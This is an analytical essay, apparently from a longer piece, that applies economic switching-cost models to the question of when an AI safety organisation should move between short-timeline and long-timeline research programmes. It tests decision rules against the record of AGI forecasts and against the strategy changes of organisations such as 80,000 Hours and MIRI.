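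The filtered estimate moves 39% of the way to each reading, which is enough because the rest of each surprise is, on average, noise. But if the forecast already lags the evidence, filtering it adds a second delay. Extrapolating a noisy forecast is at least as dangerous. If the rise from 0.15 to 0.30 was an error, adding another 0.15 doubles the error. Organisations should therefore act early on a run of revisions only if they have some reason other than the run itself to think that the forecasters are slow.

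### Sudden jumps

The formula assumes that *x* moves in steps much smaller than the band. De Lataillade's team found in simulations that it became inaccurate at smaller step sizes than they expected. They had assumed that the steps only needed to be small compared with the switching cost, but the band is usually much narrower than that.

An organisation that reviews its strategy once a year already has this problem. With *K* = 0.5 and σ = 0.3, *x* typically moves 0.3 between reviews, nearly three-quarters of the half-width. Solving their equation for yearly steps lowers the threshold from 0.41 to about 0.24, so the organisation should start the short programme when *p* reaches 62%. If it waits, its next review is a year away, and by then *x* may be far beyond the threshold.

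Rare, large jumps narrow the band much further. Suppose the forecast jumps once every five years on average and hardly moves in between, with the same total variance as before. An advantage of 0.1 would make up for a switching cost of 0.5 in five years. The organisation would learn nothing by waiting between jumps, and the next jump is more likely to leave *x* above zero than below it. So it should switch when the advantage reaches 0.1 or earlier, when *p* is at most 55%.

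Two forecasts with the same measured volatility can thus need bands of very different widths. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* makes the more general point that larger costs a firm can't recover tend to widen the band, but the effect of greater volatility depends on the process that produces it.

Waiting makes more sense when the organisation knows that important news is coming. *Wait-and-See* (Stokey, 2013) models a firm that expects a possible change in tax policy. The firm stops investing until the question is settled, then starts all the projects it had put off. Suppose *x* is 0.45, METR is due to publish a major report in a month, and there is a 10% chance that the report would make the organisation reverse a decision to switch. Waiting for the report would lose about 0.04. Switching now would create a 10% chance of wasting 2*K*, an expected loss of 0.1. The organisation should therefore wait,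 even though *x* is above the ordinary threshold.

A filter that always moves, say, 39% of the way towards each new reading also handles jumps badly. That weight reflects the average reliability of past readings, so it is a poor guide to how far to move after a single large surprise.

### Unequal costs

Leaving the long programme may cost more than returning to it, or the reverse. Suppose switching to the short programme costs *K*₁ and switching back costs *K*₂. The differential equation is unchanged, and *V* must still have zero slope at both edges. Its slope is *c* − *x*²/σ², which is zero at two points equally far from the centre. The band therefore stays symmetrical, with

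*h* = (3σ²(*K*₁ + *K*₂)/4)^(1/3)

The best thresholds depend only on the combined cost of switching and switching back. If one switch costs 0.8 and the other 0.2, the best thresholds are the same as if each cost 0.5. This is because a random walk that goes on for ever will eventually cross the band again, so an organisation that switches once will eventually switch back and incur both costs.

Discounting weakens this result, because the return switch may be far in the future. The whole band then shifts by half the discount rate times the difference between the two switching costs. In this example, the shift is only 0.015 at a discount rate of 5% a year. At 25% it is 0.075, and the organisation would start the short programme at about 0.54 and return to the long one at −0.39.

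Xia and Yao (2026), in *Optimal Two-Mode Switching with Setup Costs for a Controlled Ornstein–Uhlenbeck Process*, also allow unequal costs. In their model, the state of the world tends to return to a normal level that depends on the strategy in use. For example, a more intensive advertising campaign gradually raises the public's goodwill towards a product. They find that the best policy may have two thresholds, a single threshold for a one-way switch, or no switching after the start, depending on how much more the firm would earn by staying in one mode permanently than in the other. A safety organisation might face something similar, since a testing team becomes more useful as companies learn to trust it.

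Acting late may also be worse than acting early. Suppose the short programme's work is worth three units a year if AGI is near, while the long programme's is still worth one if AGI is far off. The advantage becomes *x* = 3*p* − (1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 1, and the break-even point falls from 50% to 25%. The same change in *p* now moves *x* twice as far, so σ doubles to 0.6 and *h* is 0.65. The organisation should start the short programme at 41% and return to the long one at 9%, compared with 70% and 30% before. The band is much lower, and it is somewhat narrower in terms of *p* because the switching cost is smaller relative to what is at stake.

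### Switches that cannot be undone, and limited time

If the organisation can never rebuild its long programme, switching has to meet a much higher standard. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) showed that firms should make an irreversible investment only when its benefits exceed its costs by a margin. Bertola (2009), in *Options, Inaction, and Uncertainty*, gives a formula for the extra return they should require. If the discount rate is 5% and the return has no trend and a volatility of 20% a year, firms should wait until the return is nearly 1.9 times the level that would justify investing if the return were certain to stay constant.

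For our organisation, the threshold also depends on how much time is left. Suppose AGI arrives at a hazard rate of λ, meaning that in any short period *dt* before it arrives, the chance of its arriving is λ*dt*. If both programmes stop producing value at that point, λ has the same effect as an addition to the discount rate *r*. The equation inside the band becomes

½σ²*V*″ = (*r* + λ)*V* − *x*

If switches are reversible, the half-width now solves *h* − tanh(α*h*)/α = (*r* + λ)*K*, where α = √(2(*r* + λ))/σ and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. If the switch is permanent, the threshold is (*r* + λ)*K* + σ/√(2(*r* + λ)). With *K* = 0.5 and σ = 0.3, the thresholds for *x* are as follows:

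| Discount rate plus hazard, per year | If *x* never changed | Reversible switch | Permanent switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.41 | never |
| 5% | 0.025 | 0.42 | 0.97 |
| 25% | 0.125 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

At 5%, a permanent switch requires an advantage of 0.97, which means being almost certain that AGI will arrive within five years. At 25%, the threshold falls to 0.55, or a *p* of about 77%, because the organisation has much less time to regret its decision. Above about 36%, the threshold rises again because the organisation has less and less time to recover *K*.

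A reversible switch becomes harder to justify as the hazard λ rises, though the effect is small at first. A 70% chance of AGI within five years implies a hazard of about 24% a year, which raises the upper threshold from 70% to about 73%. Even a programme with the greatest possible advantage, *x* = 1, takes half a year to make up for a switching cost of 0.5. An organisation that expected AGI within six months would therefore keep its current programme, unless its switching cost were lower.

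These results depend on both programmes losing their value when AGI arrives. Bertola describes a case where a similar hazard has the opposite effect. Someone who passes a steadily growing wild mushroom every day must decide when to pick it, knowing that somebody else may take it first. Once picked, it is safe. In the business version, with the figures he uses for his graphs, a firm should wait about 20 years if it has no risk of losing its opportunity, but only about two years if it faces a 10% yearly hazard of losing it.

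Uncertainty does not always make firms slow to give up. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, studies research projects in which discoveries arrive at random, and finds that a firm may abandon a project that still has a positive expected profit.

Testing the models that companies are about to release is valuable while it continues, so the arrival of AGI would cut its benefits short, as in the table. By contrast, some safeguards keep working after AGI arrives, but engineers must finish them before then. If the short programme mainly produces these, a higher hazard is a reason to start it sooner, as long as there is still time to finish them.

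## Choosing a band for a safety organisation from the forecast record

The calculations so far have used invented volatilities, but the forecast record provides estimates for some of them. Several organisations have already changed strategy partly because of timelines, and none of them used a formula.

### What organisations have done

In March 2025, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours announced on the Effective Altruism Forum that it would put nearly all its new work into AGI (80,000 Hours, 2025). It called AGI by 2030 plausible, which was much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It cited the Metaculus aggregate, Epoch AI's analysis of what might limit AI's growth, the views of AI company insiders, and a review of the arguments by Convergence Analysis, but gave no figure for any of them. The strong Metaculus median had fallen from about 35 years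 away in spring 2022 to just over five in February 2025. The February date, April 2030, is still the earliest in the readings above, so the announcement came a month after the low point.

The forecast then shifted later by more than three years, but the strategy stayed the same. 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) referred to "AGI by 2030" through January 2026, and now refers to AGI within the next decade. A note explains that the organisation puts more probability on 2030–2035 than on the years before 2030, and less than half on either. The organisation had promised a "reasonably high threshold" for changing course and planned to identify signs that the strategy was failing. A forum user, untanglerfish, asked for something firmer, such as a public commitment to return to broader work if AI investment fell below a stated sum or models failed a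 stated test by 2030. Neither version of the announcement includes such a commitment.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has changed direction more often. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reports that its researchers gave AGI before 2035 a "moderately higher" probability than they had a year or two earlier. They cited events, such as the Go victories of DeepMind's AlphaGo, rather than anyone else's forecast. MIRI was already moving towards research that could produce results sooner and towards closer work with the leading AI companies, and it sped up both shifts in response. In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on the research begun in 2017. MIRI's leaders were giving up on that research and looking for alternatives because of its results, not because AGI seemed further off.

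In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. MIRI (2024) explains that its staff already had short timelines, but that they had lost hope of finding a technical solution in time, and that politicians and the public had become more willing to listen. In a poll that autumn, the researchers' median forecast for AGI was nine years away, which would have kept our organisation on its long programme. One member of staff, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed with the change because she thought MIRI had a greater advantage in research. By MIRI's own account, it changed its main focus five times between 2000 and 2023, mostly for reasons other than timelines. An organisation with that history should not expect the benefits of a switch to last indefinitely.

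The closest thing to a published number is a 2016 forecast by Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving. It put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, at 10% or more by 2036. *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, published by Coefficient Giving, presents the forecast as part of the background to the funder's early grants. But readers can't infer from the forecast what the funder would do if the chance were 5% or 40%.

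Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks Open Philanthropy reacted far too late. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he argues that its bad timelines, with a median about thirty years away as late as 2020, determined which work got funded, though he invites readers to correct him. If he is right, the funder's slowness also slowed the rest of the field.

None of these organisations' explanations contains a numerical band, or a forecast that would make the organisation reverse its decision.

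### A band for the two-programme organisation

The first step is to choose which forecast to use. The chance that AGI arrives before a programme pays off is more useful than the median arrival date. According to AI Futures Project, Lifland in 2021 roughly shared the view of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. The median was nearly forty years away, but a programme that needed fifteen years to pay off had more than a 10% chance of being too late. Our organisation's long programme needs five years, so it should use the chance of AGI within five years.

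Drawing straight lines between the quartiles of the strong Metaculus question gives that chance at five dates. For October 2022, the line runs from zero to the 29% that forecasters gave for the end of 2030. The yearly advantage of the short programme is again *x* = 2*p* − 1, in units of one year's output from a well-chosen programme.

| Reading | Chance of AGI within five years, *p* | Yearly advantage, *x* |
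|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 18% | −0.64 |
| February 2025 | 49% | −0.02 |
| October 2025 | 36% | −0.28 |
| June 2026 | 39% | −0.22 |
| Latest, second half of 2026 | 54% | 0.08 |

The short programme is now slightly better, but at a gain of 0.08 a year it would take more than six years to make up the 0.5 lost by switching.

The loss from switching is an assumed figure, and an organisation should estimate its own by adding up the parts. Here, three months without a working team while the organisation hires testers accounts for 0.25, abandoned doctorates for 0.15, and tired staff and lost trust for the remaining 0.10. Lost trust may deserve more weight, judging by the replies to 80,000 Hours. An organiser of a university group expected to stop sending new members there for advice, and others worried about its credibility if AI progress stalled. The loss also varies within an organisation.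 80,000 Hours pointed out that listing other jobs on its job board takes little away from AGI work, whereas every article on another subject displaces one on AGI.

The next number is the volatility of *x*. The squared changes in the table add up to about 0.55 over 3.9 years, or 0.14 a year. How much of this is noise is unknown, so we need two assumptions:

- With little noise, all the movement is information. The volatility σ is 0.37, and the organisation can use the published forecast as it stands.
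- With much noise, the variance of each reading's error is four times the variance of a year's real change, as in the earlier example of a filter. The four changes then contain 3.9 years of real movement and eight errors, so the real variance is only about 0.015 a year and σ is 0.12. The organisation should use a filtered estimate, which moves about 30% of the way towards each half-yearly reading.

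With *K* = 0.5, the band formula gives half-widths of 0.47 and 0.22, which fall to about 0.32 and 0.17 for an organisation that reviews its strategy only twice a year. In terms of *p*, the bands for three assumed costs are:

| Switching cost *K* (assumed) | Little noise: band for the published forecast | Much noise: band for the filtered estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 39% to 61% | 44% to 56% |
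| 0.5 | 34% to 66% | 41% to 59% |
| 1 | 28% to 72% | 38% to 62% |

When forecasts are noisy, the band is narrower because less of their movement is real, but the filter also takes years to adjust to a lasting change.

For a forecast with a typical long tail, the 34–66% band corresponds to medians between about 3.2 and 8.3 years away, close to the invented band of three to eight years. On the latest Metaculus reading, the organisation would keep its students under every assumption in the table. Lifland and colleagues give AI a 35–65% chance of matching top experts before 2028, which would put the published *p* far above 72%. So the choice of forecaster matters more here than the choice of *K*.

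With the 34–66% band, 80,000 Hours would also have kept its strategy when the five-year chance of AGI fell from 49% to 36%. But it would not have changed strategy at 49% either. An organisation that changes at that level must think it loses little by switching, trust other forecasts more, or believe that work on early AGI is worth more than work on late AGI.

### Testing four rules on the record

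The organisation could have followed any of four rules since 2020, starting on its long programme:

- A single threshold: run whichever programme has the better than even chance of being the right one.
- A band on the published forecast: change only at 34% and 66%.
- A band on the filtered estimate: change only at 41% and 59%.
- Two successive readings: change when *p* has been on the other side of 50% at two reviews in a row.

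The test uses Kokotajlo's medians from 2020, Lifland's from 2021 and the strong Metaculus question from spring 2022. The organisation reviews each series at the end of June and December, with a last review in mid-November 2026. The Metaculus medians between readings are linear interpolations.

Most of these records give only medians, so the test assumes that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year. A median *m* years away then implies a five-year chance of 1 − 2^(−5/*m*). For the five Metaculus readings above, this formula's results are within about three percentage points of the figures from the quartiles. For November 2026, the test uses the middle of their group's range for both Kokotajlo and Lifland, a 50% chance before 2028, which implies about 95% within five years.

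| Rule | Following Kokotajlo | Following Lifland | Following Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | December 2022 | November 2026 | November 2026 |
| Band on the published forecast | June 2024, 18 months later | November 2026, no delay | no switch yet |
| Band on the filtered estimate | December 2024, 24 months later | no switch yet | no switch yet |
| Two successive readings | June 2023, 6 months later | no switch yet | no switch yet |

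The single threshold produced three switches across the three series, the published band two, and each of the others one. None produced a reversal.

Based on Kokotajlo's own probabilities, waiting for a second reading lost about 0.06 of a year's output, or three weeks' worth. Using the band on the published forecast lost 0.32 of a year's output, and using the filter lost 0.54. Switching and then switching back would have lost a whole year's output. Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 between December 2022 and June 2024, but that year came closer, so his implied chance of AGI within five years rose from 54% to 69%.

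On this record the single threshold looks best, because it led to the earliest switch and no reversals, but this was lucky. The Metaculus figure reached 49% in February 2025, and Kokotajlo's fell to 51% in January 2026. If the organisation had reviewed every published reading and its break-even point had been 48%, following Metaculus would have led it to drop its students in February 2025, return to the long programme by August and switch again in the second half of 2026. With a break-even point of 52%, following Kokotajlo would also have led to three switches, the last two within three months. The rule requiring two readings and the bands would each have avoided both round trips.

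A difference of two percentage points in an assumed number therefore changes which rule performs best, and one history isn't enough to show which is better. The three records aren't independent, because the forecasters read one another and responded to the same news. If a rule had a 30% chance of causing a damaging reversal in a period like this one, three independent records would still all show no such reversal about a third of the time, and a single record would show none 70% of the time.

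The test also benefits from hindsight. The bands are based on the volatility of readings up to late 2026, which nobody had in 2022. Kokotajlo's forecasts attract attention now partly because AI progressed quickly, and an organisation choosing a forecaster in 2020 might have picked someone else. The last reading assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. A 25% chance of a slowdown that kept AGI more than five years away would lower that reading from 95% to 71%, still above the band. Starting from the bottom of the group's range would give about 64%, just inside the band.

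### Whether early AGI should decide the matter

Some people would run the short programme even at a low *p*, as Greenblatt recommends to most of his colleagues, because early AGI is more dangerous and fewer people are preparing for it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) tests this argument by comparing full automation of AI research in 2027, 2035 and 2045.

Forethought, a research group, agrees that there is probably more takeover risk to remove if AI research is automated by 2027. But it estimates that the value of a future without AI takeover is 30–50% higher if automation comes in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. The value falls again for 2045, as authoritarian governments gain influence. Later dates also give the effective altruism community more time to grow. Forethought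 puts the community's historical growth at 10–25% a year, and at that rate the community's resources would be two to six times as large after eight years.

The best band to choose depends on who is acting. In what it describes as a rough note, Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once should concentrate on short timelines, while funders have more leverage on medium ones because money takes time to spend well. It says that people trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing AI takeover probably have most leverage if AGI is more than ten years away.

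We can include these estimates in the band. Suppose our organisation can remove twice as many percentage points of risk if AGI is near, and the future is worth 40% more if AGI is far. Work on near AGI is then worth 2/1.4, or about 1.4 times as much as work on far AGI. The break-even point falls from 50% to 41%, and the band for the published forecast moves from 34–66% to about 27–56%. The latest Metaculus reading, at 54%, would be almost at the upper edge, so a fairly modest belief about leverage can bring the organisation close to switching. But to justify running the short programme *whatever* the forecast, even at a *p* of 10%, the work would have to be nine times as valuable if AGI is near, before counting any cost of switching.

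### Splitting the work instead

A second group would rather plan for a mixture of timelines than keep switching. Ord makes this case for the community as a whole. In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on why we’re updating our career advice* (2026), Todd sets out scenarios from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades and argues that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline. A new graduate and a senior official can do very different amounts in the next two years, so they should plan for different AGI dates.

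For a single organisation, the argument depends on how much half a programme achieves. If it achieves half as much as a whole one, an organisation that runs half of each programme produces 0.5 a year whatever happens. One that specialises produces *p* or 1 − *p* a year on average, depending on which programme it chooses. At today's 54%, specialising in the better programme adds only 0.04 a year, so an organisation that already runs half of each has little reason to choose. At 75%, specialising would add 0.25 a year.

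Half a programme might achieve 70% as much as a whole one, because the first few staff do the most valuable work. The mixture then produces 0.7 and beats both specialists whenever *p* is between 30% and 70%. If half a programme achieves only 40% as much, because half a testing team can't cover a model release, the mixture produces 0.4 and always does worse than the better specialist. An organisation may be able to judge which case applies to it far more reliably than it can predict when AGI will arrive.

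Some work also belongs in both programmes. Sarma and colleagues separate investments that are useful across a wide range of AGI dates, such as the expertise to evaluate AI systems, from strategies that make sense only for particular dates. They warn that it is costly to start and stop long research programmes as forecasts shift. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) similarly argue for preparing for many challenges besides misaligned AI, including new weapons and the concentration of power.

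Testers trained for the short programme could still be useful if AGI turned out to be far off. If they kept 40% of their value, the break-even point would fall to 37.5%. Forethought similarly argues that researchers who work on short timelines could turn to other problems later. It adds that postponing some long-term work would lose value, so the two kinds of work are not equally flexible.

A mixture also makes it easier for a funder to change strategy, because the funder can shift the balance by making new grants rather than breaking off old ones. If each grantee specialises, they do not all have to switch at once.

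### Triggers based on AI progress

Perhaps the organisation should ignore forecasts and track measurements of AI instead. Lifland and colleagues revised their dates within five days of METR's November report, but surveys and medians on forecasting platforms can lag by months or longer. Measurements are also less affected by forecasters copying one another.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revisit assumptions of late AGI if AI completes multiweek software projects or substantially automates more than half of AI research. They also warn against treating such indicators as trip wires. AI has already passed professional exams and made tests obsolete that were supposed to last for years, and no single achievement led to a dramatic change in policy. People find it hard to specify a threshold in advance and argue about its meaning once AI crosses it. "More than half of AI research"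 could refer to lines of code, hours of work or important ideas, and AI's shares of these could pass 50% years apart.

An organisation also needs a forecast to interpret an indicator. The same METR report persuaded Lifland and colleagues that AI able to replace a company's researchers was likely in 2027, while Tadepalli thought it offered little evidence about the step from there to AGI. An organisation can settle part of that disagreement in advance by writing down how likely the indicator would be to occur if AGI were near and if it were far.

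Suppose *p* is 54%, and the indicator is an AI system completing a multiweek software project before the next review. The organisation assumes a 60% chance of this if AGI is within five years and a 30% chance otherwise. If it happens, the odds double and *p* rises to 70%, enough to start the short programme under the 34–66% band. If it doesn't, *p* falls to about 40%. To raise *p* from 54% to the band's upper edge of 66%, an event would have to be at least 1.7 times as likely if AGI is within five years as if it isn't. From June's 39%, it would have to be about three times as likely.

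This method uses indicators to update the forecast sooner, but the band still determines when to act. Indicators that rise together for the same reason, like the XPT results, should count as roughly one indicator.

### When little time remains

The most urgent objection is that a patient organisation may still be waiting when AGI arrives. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three on the current course. If that yearly chance held steady, *p* would be about 87% and the short programme's advantage would be 0.74 a year. The programme would have two and a half years to run on average. Switching to it would therefore gain about 1.8 years' output and lose 0.5, so the organisation should switch without delay.

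The 87% forecast is above every upper threshold in the table, so the risk of delay comes from the review schedule and the filter. Waiting six months for the next review would lose about a third of a year's output, or two-thirds of the output lost in the switch itself. Requiring two readings a month apart would lose only about three weeks' output. A filter with a fixed weight is worse. Lifland's filtered figure rose only from 32% to 51% in November 2026, although the published forecast had jumped to about 95%. As AGI comes closer, the organisation should therefore review more often and judge a large jump by the evidence behind it.

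The same alarm can lead people to abandon slow work too early. Hashim and colleagues say that some people in AI safety have given up on policy prematurely because they expect AI to start improving itself within months. California's governor-elect has said he will work with the legislature from January on proposals for emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI, and a law could pass early in 2027. An organisation that had put all legislation in its long programme would drop that work a few months before it might succeed. Before changing programmes, it should recheck how long each piece of work needs.

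Many organisations may also react to the same forecast in the same week. If they all abandon legislation, the only remaining hope of slowing AI is that the companies do it voluntarily, which the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in the article, calls "a terrible plan". One organisation can rebuild its policy team if the forecast reverses, but if the whole field lets its policy staff go, there may be nobody left to hire. Because the switch would be close to permanent for the field, the field needs stronger evidence for it than a single organisation does.
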